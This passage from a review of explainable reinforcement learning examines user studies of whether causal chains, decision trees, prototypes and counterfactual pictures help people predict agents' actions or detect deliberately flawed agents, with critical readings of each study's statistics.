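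Their explanations come from a graph of causes. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of barracks or the size of the army, and each arrow is an action through which one quantity affects another. Barracks let the agent train marines, and marines let it destroy enemy units and buildings, which earns the rewards. The researchers drew the arrows by hand and estimated the size of each effect with regression models fitted while the agent trained.

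When a user asks why the agent took an action, the system follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the beginning and end of the chain. When a user asks "why not build barracks?", it compares the chains for the two actions. It might answer that more supply depots would serve the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings better. The quantities in these chains are concepts in Sreedharan and colleagues' loose sense, because players have words for them and they matter throughout the game.

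The researchers divided 120 participants into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about them. Participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Predicting the action in four of these clips required a causal chain participants had already seen, with different quantities, and the other four required them to combine chains.

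| What participants saw earlier | Correct forecasts | Errors removed, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 53% | – |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 56% | 6% |
| Causal chain with detailed actions | 63% | 22% |
| Causal chain | 68% | 32% |

These percentages use the stricter of the paper's two scoring methods, which counts "I don't know" as wrong. The other method gives it half marks, but comparing the two methods' averages shows that participants chose "I don't know" only about six times in 960 answers.

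People who saw causal chains got about 5.5 of the eight forecasts right, against 4.2 for people who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). They also did better than people who were told only which quantity an action would increase (p = 0.035). Both of the groups that got explanations read about depots and marines in ordinary words. Familiar words alone made little difference, and most of the improvement seems to have come from connecting actions to the agent's goal. Participants did slightly worse on the clips that required them to combine chains.

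It is less clear how far these scores are above chance. The paper describes three answer options, including "I don't know", which would leave two real actions. Chance would then be 50%, and the group without explanations would have done barely better than that. If there were three real actions plus "I don't know", chance would be 33%. The comparison between groups holds in both cases.

A follow-up study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the causal equations describe the game, not the agent's policy. They explain why an action would be good, which may differ from why the agent chose it. Like the rule in the Sokoban test, they help people predict the agent only if it has learned to play sensibly.

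The follow-up therefore added a *decision tree* trained to imitate the agent. The tree is a flowchart that leads from questions about the state to an action. The follow-up also added a prediction of which later action the current one makes possible. A "distal" explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that this will enable it to attack.

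Each of the 90 participants went through three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered questions about four new clips per scenario. They answered by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know".

| Scenario | Question | No explanation | Causal chain | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | What will the agent do next? | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | What will the agent do next? | 62% | 71% | 80% |
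| Joint building task | What would you do next? | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal chains in the battle, but its test statistics fit 53%.)

Participants given distal explanations made 35% fewer errors in the battle and 47% fewer in the rescue than those given no explanation. Both differences were significant in a test comparing participants' scores (p < 0.001 and p = 0.010). Causal chains reduced errors by about 24% in each task, but with only 30 people per combination of explanation and task, neither reduction was significant on the same test (p = 0.056 and p = 0.169).

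The most striking result, 81% against 50%, comes from the joint building task. Participants in that task chose their own move to help the agent, which this report defines as own play rather than a forecast. In the two scenarios where participants did make forecasts, distal explanations had no significant advantage over causal chains.

### Learning to find AlphaZero's moves

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with much stronger players and a much stronger agent, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that people don't already have and teach them to grandmasters.

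They looked for each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity. For any position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. A *concept vector*, v, is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the position shows the concept. The method works like this:

1. Take a position and run AlphaZero's search. Record the line of play it prefers and some lines it rejects.
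2. Look for a vector with few non-zero entries for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that prevent something, reverse the inequality.
3. Keep the vector only if it is teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely finds the right moves for this concept, trains on example positions. It should then find more of the right moves in other examples than it would after training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
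4. Keep the vector only if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than the patterns in human games do. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Schut and colleagues used the final vectors to select *prototypes*, positions that exemplify a concept. In a prototype, AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the concept than a rejected line at every step. They then filtered these positions for quality.

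In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop to draw a pawn forward, which leaves a weakness near the enemy king, and then retreats the bishop to a useful square. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle moved the bishop straight to that square. These concepts have no names, so they aren't concepts in the sense used so far. The explanation consists of AlphaZero's move and its calculations.

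Four grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Schut and colleagues report percentages, but the puzzle counts follow from the design. Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, which gives 12 or 16 puzzles per phase. The paper's totals of 36 and 48 include the middle phase, which repeated the first set.

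| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The grandmasters closed 28% of the gap between their first score and a perfect score. Together, the four of them solved 11 more puzzles, and nearly half of that gain came from the player who started at zero. Treating every answer as independent gives a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the test. For such a small study, that is decent evidence that the two sets of scores differ, but it doesn't show why they differ.

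The second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied between puzzles, and the study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations in between. A control group would also have shown how much players gain from getting used to the format. After a dozen such puzzles, a strong player might well start looking for less obvious moves without having learned any concept.

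Matching AlphaZero's move also isn't quite the same as forecasting it. The grandmasters were solving puzzles, so they presumably looked for the best move. Because AlphaZero plays better than they do, any improvement in their chess should lead to more matches, whether or not they understand AlphaZero better.

The score could also understate how well the players could forecast AlphaZero's moves. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Some of them might have answered correctly if asked what AlphaZero would play. Asking for both their own choice and their forecast of AlphaZero's move could have measured chess skill and forecasting separately.

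### Predicting from a sentence about the current move

The explanations in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) are much closer to the concept sentences for Connect 4. In the paper's search-and-rescue game, a medic and an engineer move through a grid of 20 rooms. The medic rescues victims, and the engineer clears rubble that may hide them. Under the "search" strategy, an agent explores every room first, while under the "rescue" strategy it deals with rubble and victims as it finds them. Under a third strategy, the agent ignores rubble and victims and follows a fixed route.

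The method needs only a record of what the agent saw and did. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then takes the path through the tree that leads to the current action. A language model turns the conditions on that path into a short explanation, using three examples written by a human expert and included in its prompt. In one example, about 30 conditions, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", become the explanation that the engineer is moving east, probably to remove the rubble in that room.

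"Rubble" and "unexplored room" are concepts by almost any definition, and the explanation also includes a goal. Unlike the matching network of Das and colleagues, this system uses a model of the policy, though an imperfect one. For the search and rescue strategies, the trees matched the agent's action 83% to 96% of the time, and the system produces an explanation only when the tree and the agent agree.

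In the user study, 29 people, mostly university students, watched an agent move and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came in four kinds:

- *Path* is the method just described.
- *State* uses the same kind of language model, but gives it examples of the agent's states and actions instead of the path.
- *Template* lists the conditions on the path without a language model.
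- *Human* is an explanation by a human expert.

People predicted significantly better with Path than with State, Template or no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report the gains as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. However, they match the three ratios to different comparisons in the main text than in the appendix.

| Path compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
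|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |
| State | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Template | 18.14 | 4.01 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before each prediction with one, so there were about four times as many answers without an explanation as with any one kind of explanation. The comparison with no explanation should therefore have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14.15 has the smallest.

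An odds ratio of 14.15 is a very large effect. It would raise accuracy from 30% without an explanation to about 86% with one, or from 50% to about 93%. But the instructions make it hard to know what the odds ratio measures. Participants read in the introductory slides that they should decide on the agent's next move "according to the explanation", and in a later slide that they should predict "based on the explanation provided", so even those who doubted the explanation were supposed to answer from it. If the explanation is that the engineer is heading for rubble two rooms to the east, and the engineer has just moved one room east, participants can work out the next move from the text and the map.

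If people mostly took their predictions from the explanation, their accuracy should depend on whether it pointed to the right action, and it seems to have done so. According to the appendix's figures, people predicted no better with State explanations than with none, and possibly a little worse. The paper's automated tests help explain why. In some situations, the agent's current move fits both the search and the rescue strategy, but its next move depends on which one it is following. When the agent was searching in these situations, the language model GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 18 of 20 cases from Path explanations, but in only 1 of 20 from State explanations, which were based on the wrong assumption that the agent was rescuing.

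The study provides good evidence that Path explanations contain correct information about the agent's next move and that people can use it. The comparison with Template adds to this evidence, since both explanations come from the same path and people did better with the short summary than with the list of conditions. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the agent's actions afterwards without an explanation.

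Path explanations also worked poorly when a rescuing agent was about to reach its current goal. In those cases, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time from a Path explanation, compared with 65% from an explanation written with no information about the agent's policy. The path covers only what mattered for the current move, so once the rubble is gone, it gives little indication of what the agent will do next.

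Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between Path and Human explanations, and concluded that Path explanations are on a par with an expert's. That conclusion is too strong, because the test could easily have missed a real difference. Only 16 pairs of answers differed in correctness, and the reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10–6 split. Even a 12–4 split would not have been significant.

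Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them predict. They did not significantly prefer Path to State, although they predicted far better with Path. In interviews, some said that a State explanation could still be valid for an agent with a different strategy, even though it was meant to explain this agent.

### Reading an agent's decision tree or causal graph

Other researchers show people the decision tree itself. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. *ReShap* (2026) used the same task with 50 people. This tests whether people can follow the tree in front of them, which is useful to know because large trees are hard to read.

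But an answer in this task is correct if it matches the action of the tree, which is a stand-in for the original agent. The researchers chose the tree partly because it outperformed the agent, so the two must sometimes act differently. Suppose people read the tree correctly 90% of the time, and the tree matches the agent in 80% of situations. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 72% of people's answers (0.9 × 0.8) will match both the tree and the agent.

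The format of the explanation also affects how well people predict. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared a policy shown as a tree, as text and as a program. People made more correct predictions with the tree than with either of two text versions, even after an adjustment for their confidence, but they preferred to use the text. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted better with one of the text versions than with the tree. A policy in plain sentences may therefore suit beginners, while people who are used to flowcharts may predict less accurately without the tree's structure.

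The eight strategy-game experts who tested *CausalXRL* got 8 of 8 prediction questions right with a causal graph in view and 4 of 8 without it. With so few answers, a standard exact test gives p = 0.08, and the researchers call the evidence exploratory. The conditions also differed in that only experts without the graph could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had influenced the agent.

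One sample question asked which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. People can answer that by finding "enemy heavy units" on the graph and following the arrows, without forecasting an action. The other sample question asked how the agent would respond to the enemy's plan to build heavy units, which does require a forecast. A single score for both kinds of question can't show which kind the graph helped people answer.

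For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* generates sentences about the conditions for a task. For example, agents 2 and 4 can complete task C only after someone completes task A, and task B "may" also have to come first. "May" marks cases in which the agents act independently and the order can't be determined from the records. Participants answered more questions correctly with these explanations. Since such a sentence lists what has to happen before a task, it can directly answer a question about when the agents will do it, so this result too partly measures how well people read the explanation. The wording is still more useful for forecasting than a sentence like "it blocks the opponent from a win" in one respect, because it distinguishes conditions that are certain from those that are only possible.

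### Agents built on concepts remain largely untested

None of these studies used a *concept bottleneck* agent, the kind that Raman and colleagues describe, which chooses its actions based on a list of human concepts. Such an agent seems like the natural choice for a forecasting test because its policy receives only the concepts that people are shown. Direct tests of whether people can predict its next action are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. A dissertation on concept bottlenecks, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), calls more user studies the most pressing need in this research.

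One reason for the gap is that user studies are hard to run. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) points to the time, range of participants and ethics procedures they require, and proposes instead measuring how much time and memory a computer needs to run a policy. This makes it easier to compare many policies, but a person may lose their place after a few branches of a deep decision tree that a computer can run through in an instant. The measurements also don't show whether the concepts mean the same thing to the reader as they do in the policy. If an agent's "close to cyclist" switches on at ten metres and a reader imagines two, the reader will expect the car to brake later than it does, however simple the policy is.

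## Do explanations help people foresee failures and recognise a flawed agent?

People supervising an agent often don't need to predict its every action if they can tell when it is about to fail. Two user studies of agents that decide by comparing situations with stored examples report that the examples help people foresee failures. In the more recent study, however, participants could have answered every question correctly just by distrusting anything unusual. There is better evidence that explanations help people recognise a flawed agent, but those tests used pictures rather than concepts as explanations.

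### Deciding by comparison with examples

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the prototype-wrapper network. It takes an agent that has already learned its task and replaces the last step of its decision with a comparison between the current situation and a few stored examples, called *prototypes*. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write out the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

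1. The original network processes the situation as usual but stops before its final layer. The result is a list of numbers, z, often about 100 of them.
2. For each prototype, a small extra network converts z into a form that suits the comparison. The distance d between the converted list and the prototype's own list measures how much the two situations differ inside the network.
3. A formula turns the distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). Here ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.
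4. Each output of the agent, such as steering, adds up the similarities, multiplied by weights that the designers set by hand.

Suppose a driving agent steers by two prototypes, a left turn with a weight of −1 and a right turn with a weight of +1, so that a negative total means "steer left". With ε = 0.0001 and invented distances, the calculation looks like this:

| Prototype | Distance d | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
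|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.1 | 4.61 | −1 | −4.61 |
| Right turn | 3 | 0.11 | +1 | +0.11 |
| Steering | | | | −4.50 |

The car steers left, and the distant prototype has little effect on the total. Doubling its distance to 6 would change the total by less than 0.08, while doubling the near prototype's distance to 0.2 would change it by 1.35. This should make the agent easier to predict, because a person only has to work out which example the current situation resembles most. But the network computes resemblance from its internal numbers, while a person has to judge it from pictures. Two scenes that look alike to a driver may be far apart in the network, and vice versa.

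The similarities could also warn people of trouble. If a scene is at a distance of 3 from both prototypes, their contributions cancel out and the steering is zero. The same happens at a distance of 0.1 from both, as might occur on a stretch of road between two bends. But the similarities are 0.11 each in the first case and 4.61 each in the second, so someone who could see them would know that the first scene matched neither prototype. The warning isn't reliable, though, because the network may also place an unfamiliar scene right next to a prototype and steer as strongly as it would in a familiar one.

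These comparisons produce the action, so the explanation is faithful in a way that the sentences from Das and colleagues' matching network are not. But the explanation is of the wrapped agent, which may sometimes act differently from the original. The two score about the same in Car Racing, a simple driving game, averaging 220.7 for the wrapped agent and 219.6 for the original. Similar scores don't guarantee the same action on a particular bend, though, and Vamshi and Yang note that the wrapper doesn't completely mimic the original policy.

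The choice of examples strongly affects the score. A version of the wrapper that learned its prototypes while learning to drive scored only −10.2 in the same game, and one that used the centres of clusters of similar situations as prototypes scored −1.6.

### Is a prototype a concept?

The notes published with the wrapper's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describe the prototypes as representing "common concepts used in the domain". For driving, these are "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake". By this description, the designer starts with a concept and then picks a situation to illustrate it.

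Vamshi and Yang treat concept-based and prototype-based explanations as related but distinct. A concept is a general property, while a prototype is one particular moment from the agent's experience. In their view, prototypes have the advantage of needing no list of concepts or labelled data and of letting a non-expert understand the agent by analogy.

The disagreement is about whether the explanation comes from the word or the picture. A picture labelled "left turn" gives the reader a concept, in the sense used here, and an example of it. A picture alone leaves the reader to guess which of its features matter. It might be the bend, the car's position on the road or the grass at the edge.

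Studies of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, suggest that people often guess badly. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), users answered 62.1% of questions correctly when several images illustrated each prototype, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet, an older method that shows a single image. The reported p-values are consistent with random guessing scoring 50%, so a single image apparently helped very little. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful for identifying a category, and 20% of those from a related method, ProtoTree. Both methods learn their own prototypes, so examples chosen by a person may well work better.

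Even with a label, the driving prototypes give less of a reason for an action than most concept explanations do. "This looks like a left turn" more or less names the action, whereas "close to cyclist" names something about the road that led to it. A later design, the concept-wrapper network, explains a driving system using concepts of the second kind. All four prototype labels also describe normal driving rather than situations the agent handles badly, which are what a person most needs to know about to foresee a failure.

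### Will the car drive safely?

Kenny and colleagues report in their abstract that, in a user study, prototype-wrapper networks supported better calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods or agents without an explanation. Vamshi and Yang describe the same study as showing that people who saw human-chosen prototypes formed accurate mental models and could predict both successes and failures. If this description is accurate, the study is direct evidence on whether explanations help people foresee failures. However, neither summary gives the size of the advantage, and "task performance" can cover much besides forecasting.

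Vamshi and Yang wanted to avoid choosing prototypes by hand, which takes expertise and becomes impractical for something like a simulated humanoid body with 17 controls. Their method runs the trained agent, records its internal lists of numbers and labels each list with the strongest action at that moment. A small network then learns to place situations with the same action close together and those with different actions far apart, while roughly preserving which situations were close neighbours. It also learns a central point for each action. The recorded situation nearest that point becomes the action's prototype, so every action has exactly one.

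They tested these prototypes with people in Car Racing. The format of the tasks partly limited their choice of game, because four of the six describe a situation as a list of physical quantities, and a stored list of numbers is no easier to read than the list for the current situation.

Two groups of 25 people judged the same 20 scenes. One group saw the prototypes as a general explanation of the agent. The other read that the car had learned to finish the track as fast as possible and that no explanation was available. For each scene, participants saw the car's current situation and rated on a five-point scale whether it would drive safely, which is a failure forecast under the definitions used here.

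The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary version of the game and failed in all ten from an altered version with new types of road and red obstacles. Both groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. In the altered scenes, the prototype group was more alert to the coming failures, while the group without an explanation tended to overestimate safety.

The similar ratings on ordinary scenes are useful, because they suggest that the prototypes didn't simply make people gloomier about the car in general. But the design can't distinguish knowledge of the agent from a general suspicion of anything odd:

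| | Car drives safely | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 10 | 0 |
| Altered scenes | 0 | 10 |

A participant who knew nothing about the agent could have rated all 20 scenes correctly by calling every scene with a strange road or a red obstacle unsafe. If each of the four cells had held five scenes, the same strategy would have been right on only 10, the score expected from guessing.

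The prototypes may have helped mainly by making the altered scenes easier to spot. They were pictures of ordinary driving, and the other group had text instead. Anyone who compares a road full of red obstacles with pictures of a clear road will notice the difference, whether or not those pictures play any part in the agent's decisions. The study could have tested this by showing a third group the same number of randomly chosen frames from ordinary driving, without presenting them as explanations.

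The text that the other group read may also have widened the gap, because it described the car as "learning from millions of simulations", which sounds reassuring. This wouldn't have mattered much in the ordinary scenes, where the car looked safe anyway, but in the altered scenes it may have led people to dismiss sensible doubts.

It is also a little unclear which agent the prototypes explained. Vamshi and Yang write that they evaluated the original driving network in the user study, but the prototypes belong to the wrapped version. If the two versions react differently to a red obstacle, the explanation described a slightly different agent from the one participants were judging.

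It is reasonable to be suspicious of unfamiliar situations, because learned agents often fail in situations unlike those they trained on. A display that reminds an operator what normal looks like could prevent accidents. But an operator who distrusts the agent in every unfamiliar scene will also raise false alarms. If the agent copes with seven out of ten such scenes, the operator will take over unnecessarily in those seven. To know which three are dangerous, the operator needs to understand something about this particular agent, such as whether it responds to a red obstacle as if it were open road.

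Participants also rated the automatically chosen prototype for accelerating about as representative of its action as the human-chosen one, and rated the human choices slightly higher for the other actions. Newer work is moving further towards prototypes that the agent learns itself. *This State Looks Like That* (2026) presents an agent that mixes the actions attached to its learned prototypes according to how similar each prototype is to the current situation. The agent scores as well as the standard algorithm it builds on, but this doesn't show whether people can foresee its mistakes.

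### Three tests that planted a problem

A more controlled way to test understanding is to create a problem on purpose and see whether people find it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) did this with saliency maps. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) used pictures of how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) showed people the situation in which the agent would have done the right thing.

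| Study | Explanation | What participants had to say | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency maps | Which agent has the more robust strategy | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Olson and colleagues | Generated pictures | Which agent has a malfunction | 57% | 90% |
| Olson and colleagues | Similar frames from real games | Which agent has a malfunction | 63% | 47% |
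| Singh and colleagues | Generated pictures | What someone had changed to make the agent fail | 26.5% | 64.9% |

In the first three rows, the same people answered before and after seeing the explanation. Singh and colleagues compared two separate groups.

### An agent that read the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy the moves of a stronger "expert" agent in Atari games. For one kind of agent, they added a few pixels at the top of each frame that showed the expert's most likely move. These agents could do well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. For the control agents, the same pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game. Both kinds scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

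For their saliency maps, they blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured the effect on the network:

S = ½ × the sum of (score before blurring − score after blurring)² over all actions

The scores here are the numbers the network computes for each action just before turning them into probabilities. For the hint-reading agents, the hint pixels were bright.

The 31 participants, students at Oregon State University, watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. Before they saw the maps, 11 picked the control agent as more robust, 15 picked the hint reader and 5 could not tell. Afterwards, 18 picked the control agent, 8 picked the hint reader and 5 again could not tell.

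The statistical strength of a net gain of seven people depends on how many switched in the wrong direction. An exact test gives p = 0.016 if nobody did, but p = 0.065 if two did and nine switched to the right answer. The study also had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing alone could have changed some answers. Still, participants generally said they changed their minds after seeing the hint reader attend mostly to "the green dots", so the maps very probably caused the switch.

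Greydanus and colleagues also asked participants what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Of the 31 who saw the maps, 21 said that the hint reader used the hint pixels. At least three of those 21 must not have concluded that the other agent was more robust. A map directly helps people see what an agent relies on, but they still have to work out why that is a problem.

The researchers could next have asked participants how each agent would perform without the hints. Someone who has understood the map should predict that the hint reader's performance will collapse and that the control agent will perform as before. This would have properly tested whether people could foresee a failure, and the researchers could have checked the predictions by running both agents.

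### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues asked people to find a faulty agent. They had considered asking people to predict the agent's actions, but decided against it. They cite earlier work by Anderson and colleagues in which people with explanations sometimes predicted worse than chance, because agents can succeed at such games in ways that make no sense to people.

Their game was Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at approaching aliens and hides behind barriers. They wanted to give the agent a subtle fault, so they tried hiding different parts of the screen from it. When they hid half of the screen, the agent played only in the other half, which made the fault obvious. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game taking cover. Hiding the barriers made no lasting difference, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, they hid the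 strip of the screen that contains the agent's own ship. After more than three times as much training as the normal agent, the faulty one reached nearly the same average score.

The explanations were *counterfactual* pictures, which show a slightly different situation in which the agent would have chosen another action. To make one, the method starts from a compressed version of the agent's internal list of numbers for the current frame, z₀, and looks for a list z that makes this sum as small as possible:

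(distance from z to z₀)² + log(1 − probability of the other action at z)

The distance keeps the change small. The logarithm falls as the other action becomes more likely, from −0.69 at a probability of 50% to −4.61 at 99%. Another network then turns the result into a frame. In a separate test, 30 people rated the generated frames 4.0 out of 6 for realism on average, compared with 5.0 for real frames.

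For comparison, a second group saw real frames from recorded play. A search of 25 million steps looked among situations where the agent had acted differently and picked the one closest to the original in the agent's internal representation.

The 30 people in each group played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and which of four things it was blind to: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. For each of 20 explanations, they then ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. The software added up their ticks for each agent and showed them the totals before they answered the questions again.

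With the generated pictures, the number of people who found the faulty agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30. With the real frames, it fell from 19 to 14 out of 30, and the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The paper's statistics are inconsistent, since one passage reports that both groups improved significantly. But an exact test comparing only the two groups' final answers gives p of about 0.0006. The groups started out about equal, so the generated pictures clearly worked better.

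They also helped people work out what was wrong. At first, nobody in that group correctly identified the fault, although about seven would have done so by guessing at random among four objects. Watching the videos had apparently led people to the wrong objects. Afterwards, 18 of the 30 (60%) correctly said that the agent could not see its ship. In the pictures generated for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, even when other things changed.

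The real frames failed because they differed from the current situation in too many ways. Some showed extra aliens on the other side of the screen, and some came from a game that had just restarted. In one pair for the faulty agent, the ship had moved, which hid the clue people needed. Prototypes could have the same problem, since they are also real situations that differ from the current one in many ways, and people have to work out which differences matter.

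Everyone in both groups said that the explanations were useful, including the people whose answers had got worse.

The procedure gave participants a lot of help. They knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty and that the fault was a kind of blindness, and they had a list of four possible faults. Several said that the chart of their own answers influenced them most. Both groups had this help, so it can't explain the difference between them. But someone checking a new agent before release would know none of these things and might not think to tally their answers.

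### What would have made the agent succeed?

Singh and colleagues studied failures caused by changes in the agent's surroundings. They trained four agents to make coffee in a small two-dimensional world, using made-up recipes with ingredients such as lava so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. They deliberately made each agent brittle by training it in a world where nothing ever changed, and then removed, moved or blocked an object.

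The agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what the world will look like after an action. The researchers added a reverse model, which takes a later situation and an action and generates the situation that should have come before. To explain a mistake, the system takes the action the agent should have chosen, predicts its result with the world model, and then works backwards from that result with the reverse model. This produces a picture of the world in which, according to the models, the agent would have acted correctly.

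Seventy people watched the agent fail in four scenarios and saw four snapshots of each attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture with each snapshot. Participants then had to identify what someone had tampered with by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
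|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 32 of 37 (86%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| An essential object was missing | 31 of 37 (84%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |
| Something blocked an essential object | 23 of 37 (62%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| A non-essential object was missing | 10 of 37 (27%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |

The difference was significant in all four scenarios, and explanations reduced errors by 52% overall. People who received explanations took no longer to answer, and they reported more trust in the agent even though they had only seen it fail.

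The last row is the most interesting for prediction. When an ingredient is missing, anyone who knows the recipe can see why the coffee doesn't get made. When the missing object isn't part of the recipe, knowing the task doesn't help, because the failure comes entirely from what this agent learned. Only one person in 33 identified the cause without an explanation. The pictures helped, but nearly three quarters of the people who saw them still got it wrong. The explanation was therefore weakest where people most need one, when the agent departs furthest from common sense.

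In these answers, participants diagnosed failures rather than predicting them. They already knew that the agent had failed, and they could often find the cause by spotting the difference between two pictures. The method also needs someone to supply the right action, so it can only start once a person has noticed the mistake. But a person who has learned that the agent can't make coffee without some irrelevant object could use that knowledge to predict its next failure, and a scenario testing this would have been easy to add.

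### Would concepts expose the same flaws?

These three tests explained agents with pictures. How well a concept explanation would have done depends largely on where its information comes from. The matching network of Das and colleagues doesn't look inside the agent. A system like it would produce nearly the same sentences for the Breakout hint reader as for the control agent, because the two play in nearly the same way. "Moves left to meet the ball" would fit both, so participants couldn't tell which agent had learned to follow the ball.

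Explanations that draw on the network's internal activity could do better, but only if one of their concepts covers the flaw. Someone listing concepts for Breakout would think of the ball, the paddle and the wall, but probably not a few coloured dots at the top of the screen unless they already suspected that the dots mattered. A saliency map needs no such list and can highlight any part of the frame, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to look for.

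The blind spot in Space Invaders looks like a better case for concepts, because the object the agent missed has an obvious name, the ship. Olson and colleagues had participants do something similar by hand, when they went through 20 pictures and ticked items on a list of four named objects. A concept explanation could show directly how often each object affected the agent's choice. It would have to summarise many decisions to reveal the gap, since a single explanation that mentions aliens and bullets but not the ship looks normal.

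An agent that chooses its actions from a list of concepts can still have the hint-pixel problem, even if the hints aren't on the list, because the network that fills in the list from the screen can learn shortcuts too. If the expert always moves left when the ball is on the left, the network could learn to detect "the ball is on the left" from the hint. The explanation would then mention the ball and the agent would play well, but both would go wrong as soon as the hints disappeared.

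## What happened when concept explanations were tested in a self-driving car?

The most realistic test of concept explanations so far used a real self-driving car. In three incidents on a private site, a display of concepts gave the safety driver (who takes over if something goes wrong) reason to doubt a mistaken belief about why the car had stopped. In later online studies, people reportedly predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts than without them, but the university and press accounts of those studies don't include scores.

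*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, called a concept-wrapper network or CW-Net. It grew out of the prototype-wrapper network, but uses general types of situation, such as "close to cyclist", instead of individual examples. The researchers work at MIT and Motional, which develops self-driving cars. *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 2 September 2026.

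### How the planner chooses a path

The car's software has three stages. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, planning picks the path the car should follow, and control steers the car along it. CW-Net changes only the planner, which is the agent here. The original planner works like this:

1. One network summarises the scene (the car, other road users, the map and the route) as a list of numbers, h.
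2. Another network proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A third network combines h with each candidate, giving a separate list of numbers, zᵢ, for each path.
4. A final layer, R, turns each list into a single reward, rᵢ = R(zᵢ). The car follows the path with the highest reward.

The reward measures how closely a path resembles what a human driver would do. The planner learned it through *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method takes examples of behaviour, in this case 80 hours of expert human driving, and infers a reward that this behaviour would earn.

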